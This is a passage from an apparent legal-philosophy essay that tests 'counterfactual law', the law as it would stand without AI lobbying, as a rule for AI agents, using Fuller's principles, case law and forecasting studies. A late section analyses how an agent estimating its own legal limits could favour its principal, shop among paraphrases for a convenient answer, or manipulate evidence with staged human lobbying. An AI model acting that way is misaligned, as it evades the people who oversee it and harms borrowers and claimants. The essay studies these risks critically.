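*Skoma-Lux* counts against fixing L\* by letting the borrower ask the lender's agent what the rule is. The borrower would then be learning of the law by other means, which the Court did not accept as a substitute for official publication. *Heinrich* bears on the reply that L\* is meant only for the agent. Airport staff applied the list, but the Court looked at how their screening affected passengers. It said the same principles apply when EU law obliges member states to adopt measures that impose obligations on individuals.

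Officials can reasonably keep some material to themselves. One aviation security act in the legal database Lexploria leaves the technical specifications for screening equipment to a separate decision addressed to member states. A passenger needs to know whether he can bring a tennis racquet, but not how sensitive the scanner is. Similarly, a borrower needs to know the number of days, but may not need to know how the agent estimates L\*.

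The rulings don't transfer perfectly, because they concern public authorities that imposed obligations on individuals, while L\* gives the borrower no obligations and her lender is a private company. They would apply much more directly to a customs agency whose AI fined importers under L\*. The remedy in *Heinrich* was also limited. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the Court, had suggested declaring the whole regulation non-existent, according to a summary from the European Court of Justice (2008), but the Court only denied the annex any force against individuals. A designer could similarly let counterfactual law restrain the agent but never let the agent rely on it against someone. That would protect the borrower in Case 2, but it wouldn't help the nurse, who needs the agent to act, and it would still leave the borrower in Case 1 guessing on day 9.

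### Publishing the instruction without the content

A company could easily announce that its agents obey the law as it would stand without AI influence. This would be worth doing, because voters and regulators could then debate the policy. But nobody could use the announcement to work out what a specific rule requires, such as how long a notice period must be.

Manes describes cases in which the public knew the outline of a rule but not its content. For years the US government disclosed that it put people on terrorist watch lists on "reasonable suspicion", but refused to say what it had to suspect them of. One Stanford graduate student ended up on the No-Fly List because an FBI agent misunderstood a form, and the error came to light only at a trial years after she sued. Anyone could read in section 215 of the Patriot Act that the FBI might obtain "tangible things" that were "relevant to an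 authorized investigation", but the public didn't know that a secret court had interpreted those words to allow mass tracking of telephone calls. Manes treats how much detail the government discloses about a law as a separate measure of how objectionable the secrecy is.

Much ordinary law also lacks detail. A driver told to take reasonable care gets no list of what that includes, but she knows how careful people drive, and courts have published thousands of decisions about drivers who weren't careful. A borrower told to expect the law as it would have been has no comparable experience to draw on, and would also find it hard to work out what that law is.

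L\* also differs from the secret laws in Manes's study because nobody is hiding it. Journalists obtained the watch-list rules in 2014 because somebody had written them down and somebody else leaked them. Where L\* contains a rule that no legislature ever wrote, there is no text to leak or declassify, so someone has to write the rule before anyone can publish it.

### A public register of departures

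One repair would be an official register of every point on which counterfactual law departs from enacted law. The entry for car loans would record that the statute requires 10 days' notice, that AI agents must give 30, when this took effect, and why the registrar thinks AI lobbying caused the difference. On any point not listed, AI agents would follow the statute. If a single register covered all AI systems, the borrower would not have to find out which company's model her lender uses.

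This would serve each of Fuller's purposes. The debt adviser would read it, and it wouldn't matter much if few other people did. *Secret Law Revisited* distinguishes secret law from law that merely attracts little notice, which it argues isn't necessarily a problem.

But suppose the register says 30 days and is wrong, because the legislature would have settled on 21. If the agent has to obey the true L\*, it can take the car on day 22, and a borrower loses her car because she trusted the register. If the agent has to obey the register, she is safe, but then the register is the rule that binds the agent, and L\* is the standard the registrar tries to meet. The second arrangement is clearly better for publicity, and it works like the constitutional rules on publishing statutes that Fuller mentions.

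It does mean that the registrar is making rules, and the AI might influence the registrar as well as the legislature.

Delay would probably be a common problem. Bobek (2007) recounts that on the day the Czech Republic joined the EU, existing EU law had not yet been printed in the new languages, although the printed edition was its only legally binding source there. The first volumes appeared that summer and the last in March 2006, nearly two years late. Those laws only needed translating and printing, whereas a registrar would first have to decide what each entry should contain. In the meantime the agent could use the 10-day period. A designer could close the gap by making the agent keep to the stricter old rule whenever a statute loosens it, until the registrar releases the agent from that rule, but the agent would then have to wait for good reforms too. The register would also grow with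 AI's part in lawmaking. It might start at a few pages, but it would become a second statute book if AI came to influence most legislation.

### A published copy from a fixed date

On publicity alone, the snapshot rule is much better than L\*. No registrar has to write new law, because a legislature has already written every statute in the snapshot, and some official databases let readers view legislation as it stood on a past date. The borrower would need a notice that her lender's agent follows the older law, since otherwise she would read only the current statute. With the notice and the date, she or her adviser could find the 30-day period in minutes.

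But the copy goes out of date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), a later aviation security regulation that does have a published annex, keeps the law consistent by repealing its predecessor and providing that references to the old regulation count as references to the new one. An agent at an airport that followed a snapshot from 2014 would still be applying the predecessor. It would also miss every statute passed since, including any passed to control AI, such as the licensing act for AI lenders.

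A designer could fix the missing statutes by borrowing from the one-way rule and letting the snapshot only add restrictions to enacted law. But the agent would still be bound by old restrictions that people had repealed for good reasons, with no AI involved. Replacing the snapshot every year would remove these restrictions, but it would also bring in whatever AI lobbying had achieved, so the lender's agent would get its 10-day period at the next update. People could vet each change before it entered the new snapshot, but they would then have the registrar's job of deciding which changes AI had caused and what the law would otherwise have been.

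## Knowability: finding out what a legislature would have done

Whoever keeps a register of departures, or vets each change before it enters a new snapshot, has to decide what the legislature would have done without the AI. So does the lender's agent if it follows counterfactual law directly, and so does a judge who hears the borrower's complaint. They could fail because nobody can find the correct answer with ordinary effort, or because there is no correct answer, in which case more effort won't help.

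### A vote of 51 to 49

Suppose the amendment that cut the notice period from 30 days to 10 passed by 51 votes to 49. A tie would have defeated it, so it would have failed if one supporter had voted no. Five supporters wavered before voting yes, and all five heard from the trade association's AI. An investigator interviews them and concludes that each had a 10% chance of voting no if the AI had not been involved. Assume that these chances are independent and that none of the 49 opponents would have switched.

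Without the AI, the amendment passes only if all five still vote yes, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59%. The probability that it fails is therefore

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41.

The AI probably made no difference to any particular member, yet there is a 41% chance that it changed the law.

That figure depends heavily on assuming that the five members decide independently. If all five follow the same party whip and would have moved together, the amendment had only a 10% chance of failing. If at most one would have defected, but it could have been any of the five, the chance was 50%. So an investigator who correctly estimated each member's chance of defecting at 10% could still put the amendment's chance of failing anywhere between 10% and 50%.

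A real inquiry would have to settle more questions. Lobbying can change a bill before anyone votes on it, and without lobbying the committee might have written 21 days into the bill. Without its AI, the trade association would probably have hired human lobbyists, and someone would have to guess whether they could have won over the same five members.

Many votes are much easier to judge. If the amendment had passed by 90 to 10 and the AI had reached only five members, anyone could work out from the public record that it would have passed without the AI. The hard cases are mostly close votes and negotiated wording, which are also where lobbying is most likely to matter.

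### Whether there is an answer to find

The 41% could measure the investigator's ignorance. In that case, the amendment definitely would have passed or definitely would have failed, and a better investigator could get closer to the truth. But it is also possible that there is no fact about whether it would have passed.

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such questions in *Counterfactuals* (1973). Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the possible histories where A happens that are otherwise most like ours. The definition of L\* as the law in the nearest history without the AI's influence relies on the same idea. In a 1979 paper Lewis added that a near history should match ours exactly until shortly before the change, diverge in some small way, and then follow the ordinary laws of nature. Here the small divergence might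 be that the trade association never switches on its lobbying agents. Lewis gave little or no weight to rough resemblance after that point, so the investigator can't assume that the five members vote yes simply because they did in reality.

Sometimes several alternative histories are equally close to the actual one. W. V. Quine asked what would have been true if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Bizet could have been Italian or Verdi could have been French, and neither change is smaller than the other. Lewis concluded that "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Verdi would have been French" are both false. Robert Stalnaker, who developed a rival account, thought that such statements are neither true nor false. On either view, there is no fact to discover about which composer would have had a different nationality.

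The vote may be like this if, for example, a wavering member's decision depended on who happened to phone last. The amendment would then pass in some of the nearest histories and fail in others that are equally near. The 41% would describe how those histories divide, and even a perfect investigator would arrive at the same number and could not find a more definite answer. The philosopher Alan Hájek goes much further, arguing that most everyday counterfactuals are strictly false because the world is full of chance.

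That ground alone does not justify rejecting counterfactual law. Courts hold a speeding driver liable if they find it more likely than not that the pedestrian would have escaped injury had the driver kept to the limit. A designer could adopt the same standard. Since the amendment had a 59% chance of passing without the AI, L\* would then contain the 10-day period, whether or not there is a deeper fact about what the legislature would have done.

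But the designer could have chosen a convention other than the more-likely-than-not standard. The agent could follow the strictest law found in any of the nearest histories, which is 30 days. It could also take a probability-weighted average, which is about 18 days, a period that nobody in the legislature proposed. Applied to ten amendments like this one, the more-likely-than-not standard would accept all ten, although about four of them would have failed without the AI. The phrase "the law as it would stand without the AI" doesn't specify which convention to use, so a borrower who knew everything about the vote would still have to find out which one her lender's agent used.

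Another reason to doubt that an answer exists comes from Doerfler (2017). *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* argues that the US Congress has no collective intention, so legislative intent is a fiction. If L\* depended on what the legislature as a body wanted, there would then be no answer to find. But L\* mostly depends on which text would have won enough votes, and members can vote for the same text without sharing an intention. Doerfler's argument matters more when L\* contains a vague provision and someone has to say what an imaginary legislature meant by it.

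### From one amendment to a whole statute

Suppose the repossession statute has had 20 amendments instead of one, and an investigator has a 95% chance of correctly judging whether each would have passed without AI. If the errors are independent, the probability of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy, the probability is about 82%, but few people would claim to be 99% sure about a close vote.

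When provisions stand alone, a defender could fairly reply that the borrower needs only one number, not the whole statute, and has a 95% chance of getting it. But provisions often depend on each other. The notice period may run from the day of default, and a different amendment may have redefined default. Her lender's agent handles every kind of case, so it needs nearly the whole statute.

The errors also depend on each other, because earlier votes affect later ones, and the 36% figure does not account for this. If the first amendment had failed, its sponsor might never have proposed the second, or might have lost an election and been replaced by someone who wanted a 60-day period. An investigator who gets an early vote wrong will therefore judge later votes on the basis of events that would not have happened.

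### Courts already ask what would have happened

The best reply to these difficulties is that courts already ask what lawmakers would have done in different circumstances. US law has at least four practices of this kind.

The closest analogy is severability, where a court decides whether the rest of a statute survives when part of it is unconstitutional. The standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it gave workers who lost their jobs a first right to be hired by other airlines. The Labor Department could write regulations for the scheme, but either house of Congress could veto them. The Court later held that vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional, and 14 airlines argued that the whole scheme was therefore invalid. The Court had to decide whether Congress would have enacted the hiring right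 without the veto.

The trial court, in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984), decided that Congress would not have passed the hiring right without the veto. No other section of the act contained a veto, so the judge inferred that Congress considered this one essential. The appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the appeals court. It noted that the hiring right was detailed enough to work with hardly any regulations, and that Congress's debates had given a great deal of attention to protecting workers and very little to the veto. The trial and appeals courts had the same statute and a good record of how Congress came to pass it, yet they reached opposite answers.

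The question is manageable because the Court chooses only between striking down the whole statute and striking down the invalid part, and because it presumes that the rest survives unless it is evident that Congress would not have enacted the rest alone. The Court never has to write new text. If it guesses wrong, Congress can pass a new law.

Even so, the test has lost support among the Justices. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not forbid states to authorise sports betting, and then struck down the rest of the act because it concluded that Congress would not have wanted it to stand alone. Three Justices disagreed on the second point. One of them, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wrote that it was "scarcely arguable" that Congress would have preferred no statute at all, as Geidner reported in *The Supreme Court Clears The Way For Sports Betting*. Justice Clarence Thomas (2018), in his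 concurrence in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, joined the majority but attacked the test. He wrote that Congress rarely expects part of its statute to fail, so it probably had no intention on the question. Without evidence of what Congress intended, he argued, judges are likely to fall back on their own view of the best statute. He added that even a well-proven hypothetical intention is not law, because it never passed both houses and went to the president. He traced the test to a Massachusetts decision of 1854.

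*Whither Severability After Murphy v NCAA?* (Dorf on Law, 2018) calls the objection to hypothetical intent mostly sound, but not a reason to abandon severability. In *Severability First Principles*, Baude (2023) would keep severability without guessing what the legislature would have done. He argues that courts should enforce whatever remains of a statute unless an enacted rule provides otherwise, because valid statutes are law and "unenacted hopes and dreams" are not. He concedes that judges must look beyond the text in harder cases, where two provisions are unconstitutional only in combination.

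The Court has moved toward his view. *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) concerned a ban on robocalls with an exception for calls to collect government debts. The lead opinion, which lacked a majority, doubted that courts are equipped to reconstruct what an earlier Congress would have wanted. It relied instead on a severability clause, in which Congress states in advance what should happen if part of an act is held invalid. Baude notes that Congress enacted the clause in 1934 and the provisions in dispute in 1991 and 2015.

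Legislatures could write a similar clause for AI. The act that cuts the notice period could provide that AI agents must keep to 30 days if an inquiry later finds that AI lobbying secured the act's passage. The inquiry would still have to answer a counterfactual question, but only with yes or no, and everyone could read the consequence in the statute. But the clause would not help with statutes already in force, and an AI that lobbied for the act might also have lobbied about the clause.

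A version of the problem with 20 amendments also arises in severability. Many statutes besides the airline act contained legislative vetoes. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Severability, Checks & Balances, and Executive Power* grants that, for any one of these statutes, it may be persuasive to say that Congress would have given officials the same power without the veto. This is hard to believe for all of them together, because Congress would then have given the executive vast unchecked power. Courts hear one case at a time, so they never have to accept all of these conclusions together, whereas an AI that follows L\* has to accept all of its answers at once.

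Courts use the same-decision test when a bad motive may have influenced a decision. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a suburb of Chicago had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing, and the Supreme Court set out how to decide whether race explained the refusal. The challengers must first prove that a racial purpose played a part. The village can then try to prove that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. The challengers failed at the first step, so the Court did not have to determine what the village would have done without a racial purpose.

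In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether part of Alabama's 1901 constitution would have been adopted without its framers' wish to disenfranchise Black citizens. The provision took the vote from anyone convicted of a crime "involving moral turpitude", and the state had applied it to two people who had passed bad cheques. The Court held that it would not have been adopted without that wish. The evidence was unusually good, because the president of the constitutional convention had said in his opening speech that the convention's aim was to establish white supremacy.

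A designer could copy this structure for L\*. A borrower would have to prove that AI lobbying contributed to the 10-day period, and the lender would then have to prove that the amendment would have passed anyway. This is sensible because the lender's trade association has the records. On the figures above, the lender would narrowly succeed. But the Court in *Hunter* only had to decide whether to strike down one provision, and Alabama's lawmakers remained free to adopt a new one for lawful reasons. L\* would need a replacement immediately, and somebody other than the legislature would have to supply it. The evidence is also likely to be weaker than a convention president's speech, particularly where the influence is a slant that nobody noticed at the time. Courts also usually refuse to investigate how a statute got its votes, though race cases are an exception.

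Federal courts' predictions of state law are an easier case than either. The federal judge is predicting a court that exists, which has published opinions and will go on publishing them. The judge can also ask that court directly through certification, a procedure for sending it a question of state law, which Baude lists among the tools available. And when a federal court guesses wrong, the state court can correct it. In 2009 a federal appeals court predicted that Pennsylvania's highest court would adopt a new approach to defective products. In 2014 the Pennsylvania court considered that approach and declined to adopt it. Five years is a long time to have the wrong rule, but the error was discovered. A judge applying L\* can't certify a question, because the courts that could answer it belong to a history that never happened.

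Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, called the last practice "imaginative reconstruction". In a 1983 article he advised judges who face a gap in a statute to put themselves in the position of the legislators who enacted it and work out how they would have wanted it to apply. When this fails, he wrote, the judge should look for the most reasonable result by those legislators' standards. The enacted words limit how much the judge has to imagine. A judge might ask how the drafters of a 1950 repossession statute would have treated an electric scooter, but the statute, its purpose and its 30-day period do not change. If the legislature dislikes the answer, it can amend the statute. Under L\*, whoever applies the law has to imagine the statute's words as well.

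The severability test and imaginative reconstruction have both drawn heavy criticism, even with these limits. Still, they answer the objection that counterfactual questions have no place in law. A designer could make L\* more like them by restricting it to a few named statutes, adding a presumption in favour of one side, and providing a tribunal to hear disputes. The presumption would then decide most close cases. If L\* kept every amendment unless it was evident that the amendment would have failed without AI lobbying, the 10-day period would stand, and so would much of what that lobbying achieved.

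### Whether capable AI solves the problem

Perhaps judges struggle with these questions only because they are human. AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting, a closely related task. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in the contest, which covers general forecasting and is open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction.

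*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the most detailed figures. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935, so equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time). A year earlier the bots had trailed by about 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard. AI can probably predict whether a legislature will pass an amendment next month about as well as an expert can.

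Metaculus scores forecasts against what happens. If a bot gives an amendment a 59% chance of passing, the legislature's vote settles the question, and over hundreds of questions a badly calibrated bot loses points. But the question "Would the amendment have passed without AI lobbying?" never resolves, so a bot could be wrong about it every time without affecting its score.

This problem has a partial solution. According to Hindustan Times, developers improve their bots by giving them snapshots of past data, having them predict events whose outcomes are already known, and using the mistakes to correct them. A registrar could do the same with votes from before AI lobbying began. If the legislature passed about 59% of the amendments to which the bot gave a 59% chance, the registrar would have good reason to trust it on ordinary legislative politics. No court deciding a severability case has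 had a tool with such a track record. The registrar could then give the bot everything known up to the day before the trade association's AI got involved, and ask it about the 10-day amendment.

The track record wouldn't cover the hardest step, though, which is to remove the effect of AI lobbying and work out what human lobbyists would have done in its place. The old votes involved no AI lobbying, so the bot's success in predicting them is little evidence that it can do this. The test would also become less reliable over time. Once AI systems draft bills and brief members everywhere, the legislature will no longer resemble the one in the old data, and there will be no new votes free of AI influence to test against.

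Estimating L\* also requires interpretation, because the nearest history has its own courts. The evidence on this is less encouraging. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five openly available language models to judge whether chatbot responses complied with a rule. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude and took the responses from real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of the conversations.

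He and colleagues then tested the five rules with the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. They told all five models to use the same interpretive strategy, chosen from 12 modelled on those judges use, such as reading a rule narrowly. The models generally disagreed most without a strategy, though not every strategy reduced disagreement on every rule. These numbers are easy to overstate, because one dissenter out of five counts as disagreement and a notice period of 10 days is much clearer than humanity's benefit. But an instruction to obey "the law as it would stand without AI influence" is itself fairly vague, so two lenders whose agents run on different models could sincerely arrive at different laws.

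AI does better when it has a definite rule to apply. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the human judges. Prompts that urged the model to behave more like a human judge made no difference. In later experiments on which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and made mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

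This result is good for an AI that follows enacted law but mixed for L\*, because the judges and legislators in the nearest history are human and respond to sympathy, friendship and fatigue. A model that reasons as the statute books say judges should could predict the wrong decision in exactly the cases where people departed from the books.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect a model's answer. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios about interpreting contracts. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), he found that models answered unreliably as the wording changed, in ways that differed from model to model. The paper's own tests also found unstable interpretations. A much smaller study, Scher's *Beyond Words* (2025), compared GPT-4 Turbo with a federal appeals court on whether a legal text was ambiguous. They differed in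 four of eight cases.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are old models, and eight cases is a very small sample. Today's best systems are far more capable and may well be more consistent. But a model that answered "21 days" to all 2,000 versions of the borrower's question would only have shown that it was consistent. Scher could at least compare the model's answers with what a court had decided, whereas there is no actual decision to compare with a prediction of what a legislature would have done.

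### An agent that estimates its own limits

The lender's agent is also a poor choice of investigator because it has a stake in the answer. Counterfactual law should stop the agent from gaining by AI lobbying, but if the agent works out L\* for itself, it can loosen its own limits without lobbying anyone, by concluding that the legislature would have passed the 10-day amendment anyway.

The agent wouldn't need to be very dishonest to favor the lender. A slight preference for pleasing the lender, picked up in training and never noticed, might be enough. Suppose the agent uses the more-likely-than-not standard. If each of the five wavering members had a 10% chance of voting no, the amendment probably would have passed, and the agent can take the car after 10 days. If each had a 13% chance, the amendment had a just over 50% chance of failing, and the agent has to wait 30 days. Nobody can reliably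 tell 10% from 13% by interviewing a politician. The agent could also phrase the question several ways and keep the most convenient answer, and Choi's paraphrases suggest that some models wouldn't need many tries.

People interpret their own obligations all the time, and a company's tax lawyers tend to find that it owes less. An AI that follows enacted law has a similar incentive. But tax lawyers know that an authority may audit the return and that a court can rule against them. An auditor checking the agent's estimate of L\* would have only another estimate to compare it with. Reading the agent's explanation wouldn't settle the matter either. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises supporters of AI interpretation for treating a persuasive answer as proof that a principled process produced it. Eric Posner similarly said in his lecture that AI systems give plausible reasons, but that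 it isn't clear those reasons drove the decision.

The obvious remedy is to take the estimate away from the agent. Another company's model could make it, but if L\* binds all AI systems, a laxer answer would loosen that model's limits too. Human investigators have no such stake, but they would be slow and would probably rely on AI. Requiring the agent to follow the stricter law whenever it is unsure would weaken its incentive to favor a laxer answer, but it would also delay good reforms and give the agent a reason to become sure of the laxer answer.

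An AI could influence the evidence as well. Investigators will be much less suspicious of a 70 to 30 vote than of a 51 to 49 vote, but the larger majority might mean only that the AI lobbied harder and persuaded 20 members instead of five. An AI that expected an inquiry could also arrange for human lobbyists to make the same case in public, so that the amendment looked inevitable. Counterfactual law may be uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, but the agent has to act on an estimate of it, and an AI can influence that estimate.

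## Congruence: acting on rules that were never declared

Even if investigators could always work out what counterfactual law requires, and anyone could look it up, an AI that followed it would sometimes act against the law in force. If the AI worked for the state, the state would sometimes apply different rules to citizens from the ones the legislature had enacted. Fuller's principle of congruence is about this kind of mismatch.

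### Who has to act as the rules say

Fuller heads his discussion "Congruence between Official Action and Declared Rule", so the principle binds the people who administer the law, such as judges, police officers and tax inspectors. He lists many things that can destroy congruence, including mistaken interpretation, bribery, prejudice, indifference and the drive toward personal power. Whether the cause is an honest failing or a crime, a person who planned around the announced rule loses out.

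Fuller cared about congruence because he saw law as a reciprocal enterprise between lawgiver and governed, as *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) describes it. The government asks citizens to follow the rules it has announced, and in return it assures them that it will judge them by those rules. If it abandons its side completely, citizens no longer have a reason to keep theirs. Similarly, Fuller argues, telling a man he has a duty to vote won't move him if he knows nobody will count his ballot. He thought only a "sufficient rupture" in such a relationship releases people from their duties, so one bad decision by one official is not enough.

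Ordinary people have no such assurance to give. Waldron (2023), in *Faces of the Rule of Law*, separates three demands made in the name of the rule of law: that officials obey the law, that lawmakers make laws people can follow, and that ordinary people obey the law. He places Fuller's eight principles under the demand on lawmakers, though he notes that congruence comes close to the demand on officials. He is unsure whether obedience by ordinary people belongs to the rule of law at all. The philosopher Gerald Postema thinks it does not, because the ideal is chiefly about abuse of power, not rule-breaking. Waldron included it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Rule of Law*, but now wonders whether he did so too quickly.

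The lender's agent is in the position of an ordinary person. In Case 1 it waits longer than the statute requires, which is lawful. In Case 2 it takes the car before the statute allows. The borrower can sue, but taking the car early is no more an incongruence in Fuller's sense than a burglary is. Incongruence would begin if a police officer or judge knew that the statute required 60 days and let the lender keep the car anyway.

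Whether the objection applies depends on the AI's job, not on who owns it. A private contractor's AI that decides welfare claims for the state is doing official work, while a ministry's AI that books meeting rooms has no power over anyone. The objection applies directly to an AI that follows counterfactual law when it assesses taxes, grants benefits or polices the streets. This is awkward for anyone who wants to add counterfactual law to law-following AI, because O'Keefe and colleagues consider law-following AI most valuable where agents do officials' work.

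### A refused heating payment

Suppose a state pays poor households $150 a month toward heating for the five months of winter. The income limit used to be $1,600 a month. A charity's AI agents briefed legislators, drafted an amendment and persuaded the legislature to raise the limit to $2,000. Assume the limit would have stayed at $1,600 without them. A school cook who earns $1,800 a month reads the statute, sees that she qualifies and applies. The welfare agency's AI follows counterfactual law and refuses her, so she loses $750 over the winter.

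The legislature announced a limit of $2,000, but the AI, acting as an official decision-maker, applied a limit of $1,600. A human caseworker would have given the cook the money. None of the failings on Fuller's list, such as misreading the statute, bribery or prejudice, quite describes what the AI did, but the list was only a set of examples.

The agency also had no authority to refuse. Accountability Round Table, a group concerned with accountable government, quotes a rule that the British judge Tom Bingham drew from the rule of law, which is that public officers must use their powers in good faith, for the purpose for which they were given, and within their limits. The group adds that an official has no power beyond those limits. The legislature gave the agency the power to decide who earns less than $2,000, but not which of the legislature's amendments deserve to count.

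One caseworker who misremembers the limit might wrongly refuse a few hundred people before a supervisor notices. If 100,000 households have incomes between $1,600 and $2,000, an AI that decides every claim would, by design, withhold $75 million from them each winter. That is much closer than an ordinary mistake to the rupture Fuller had in mind. The state still requires the cook to report her income honestly and pay her taxes on time, and it enforces those rules as written.

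A designer could reply that counterfactual law governs only the AI's own conduct, while enacted law governs how it treats other people. That distinction is useful for a police AI. Suppose AI lobbying legalised street trading without a permit. A private delivery agent that follows counterfactual law won't trade without one, but a police AI that applied the same law to other people would wrongly arrest traders for something lawful. The distinction doesn't help the cook, though, because the heating statute is addressed to the agency, so paying her is the AI's own conduct.

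If AI lobbying had instead cut the limit from $2,000 to $1,600, the agency's AI, following counterfactual law, would pay the cook $750 that the statute does not allow her. She would be unlikely to complain unless the state later discovered the overpayment and demanded it back. But the agency would still have spent public money without authority, and taxpayers were entitled to expect that it would not.

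Official restraint is much less of a problem where enacted law gives officials a choice. Suppose AI lobbying persuaded the legislature to let police search phone records without a warrant. A police AI that follows counterfactual law applies for a warrant anyway. It breaks no enacted law, because the statute permits warrantless searches but does not require them, and no citizen loses anything she was entitled to under it. Congruence is therefore a strong objection to counterfactual law where enacted law gives officials a duty, but only a weak one where it gives them discretion. The objection keeps some force because an AI that refused on principle ever to use a power would come close to repealing it, which is hard to reconcile with Bingham's requirement that officials use powers for their purpose.

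The one-way rule, under which counterfactual law can only add restrictions, gives sensible results in these examples. The AI pays the cook $750 when the statute entitles her to it, pays her nothing when the statute excludes her, and gets the warrant.

Someone could reply that refusing the cook serves a different part of the rule of law, the requirement that officials be under the law themselves. Waldron quotes Thomas Hobbes on why this is hard to arrange. A sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him was never really bound by it. A welfare agency's AI that can influence welfare statutes is a little like that sovereign, and counterfactual law is an attempt to bind it. But Waldron thinks the constraint has to come from norms that meet something like Fuller's principles. A government that behaves well because it fears mobs or bishops is constrained, but not by law. Counterfactual law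 meets several of Fuller's principles badly. In the cook's case it also constrains the wrong party, since the agency loses nothing by refusing her.

### People who hold themselves to more than the law

People and businesses often hold themselves to stricter standards than the law requires, which is a strong argument against the congruence objection. A bank may turn down loans that its regulator would allow, a pharmacist may ask for identification from anyone who looks under 30, and an employer may give six months of parental leave where the statute requires three. Few people would say that these standards damage the rule of law, and a country that forbade them would be less free. If a lender may wait 30 days out of kindness, its AI agent should presumably be allowed to do so on the ground that the legislature would have kept the old rule without the AI's influence.

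The argument succeeds for a single private lender, because a law that permits a loan does not require anyone to make it. When an agent refuses the newly hired nurse a car loan under a repealed ban on lending to people in their first six months at work, it treats her no worse than cautious human lenders treat applicants every day, and she can apply to another lender.

The argument doesn't extend to the welfare agency. A pharmacist is free to adopt a strict policy because the sales he gives up are his own, but the agency has no similar freedom because the money it would withhold is the cook's.

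It also weakens as more lenders use the same model. Suppose the nurse applies to five lenders, and each has a 30% chance of refusing people in their first six months. If the lenders decide independently, the chance that all five refuse her is

0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024,

or about 1 in 400. If all five use the same model, and there is a 30% chance that its developer has made it follow counterfactual law, the chance that all five refuse her is 30%. The average lender is no stricter than before. What she has lost is the variety that used to protect her from any one lender's policy, and Kolt expects many agents to run on only a few models.

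Waldron discusses a related exchange, although his subject is people who break the law rather than exceed it. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens asking whether a city can survive if individuals set its judgments aside. People still put the question to law-breakers as "What if everyone did that?" The usual answer is that most people won't, and Waldron grants that one person's disobedience ordinarily does little to the legal system. A company whose model handles most of the country's car loans can't give that answer, because the policy it chooses for one nurse applies to nearly all of them.

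Even then, calling the result incongruence would stretch Fuller's principle. The legislature repealed a ban on lending to new workers, but it never promised that anyone would lend to them. If every human lender had kept the six-month rule out of caution, the repeal would have achieved just as little, and most people would call that a failure of the market. The problem is that one private company has acquired something like a regulator's power. The legislature could respond by requiring lenders to consider new workers. An agent under counterfactual law would obey that statute if the legislature passed it without AI help and the agent's baseline keeps laws made in response to how AI behaves.

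The comparison with private standards fails completely if the state makes counterfactual law compulsory. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require agents in some high-stakes settings to be law-following, and a legislature could also require them to follow counterfactual law. The lender could then no longer drop the six-month rule. The nurse would face a state rule that private companies carry out, and she could fairly demand that it meet the standards for state rules. So the objection from private standards works only for a company that adopts counterfactual law for its own agents, and it weakens as the company's market share grows.

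### If the agency publishes the instruction

Suppose the welfare agency had announced on its website, before the winter, that its AI decides every claim under the law as it would stand without AI influence. The agency could then answer the cook that the refusal was congruent, because official action matched a rule the agency had declared.

The reply does show that the AI followed its instruction, and so that nobody refused the cook on a whim, for a bribe or because of a grudge. An auditor could check whether the AI used the same $1,600 limit for every applicant. That is a real improvement over an official who makes up a new limit each day.

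But it does not show consistency with the statute, which is the rule the legislature gave the cook. She now has one announcement that grants the money and another that may take it away, and the agency has followed the second, which it wrote itself. King Rex could have cured his last failure the same way, by announcing that his judges would decide each case by the code he wished he had written. The judgments would then have matched his announcement, but the published code would have been no more useful to his subjects than before.

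Harmon's account of Fuller helps explain the problem. Kenneth Winston, who edited Fuller's essays, stresses the distinction between legislation and what Fuller called managerial direction. Legislation gives citizens baselines for running their own lives, while managerial direction tells subordinates in detail how to achieve a superior's objectives. The agency's instruction to its AI is managerial direction. Even an excellent instruction, faithfully followed, may not be what the cook relied on when she worked out whether she could afford to heat her flat.

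DBx (2021), an economics blogger, quotes Fuller as writing that a government must keep to its publicised rules and must also respect the justified expectations it creates by how it treats situations those rules do not cover. DBx takes this to mean that law is more than the words a government puts on paper. The second requirement does not justify the agency's refusals, though a defender might argue that after a few winters everyone earning $1,800 would expect to be refused. It adds to the first requirement rather than replacing it, and it applies only where no announced rule controls the situation, whereas the $2,000 limit controls this one.

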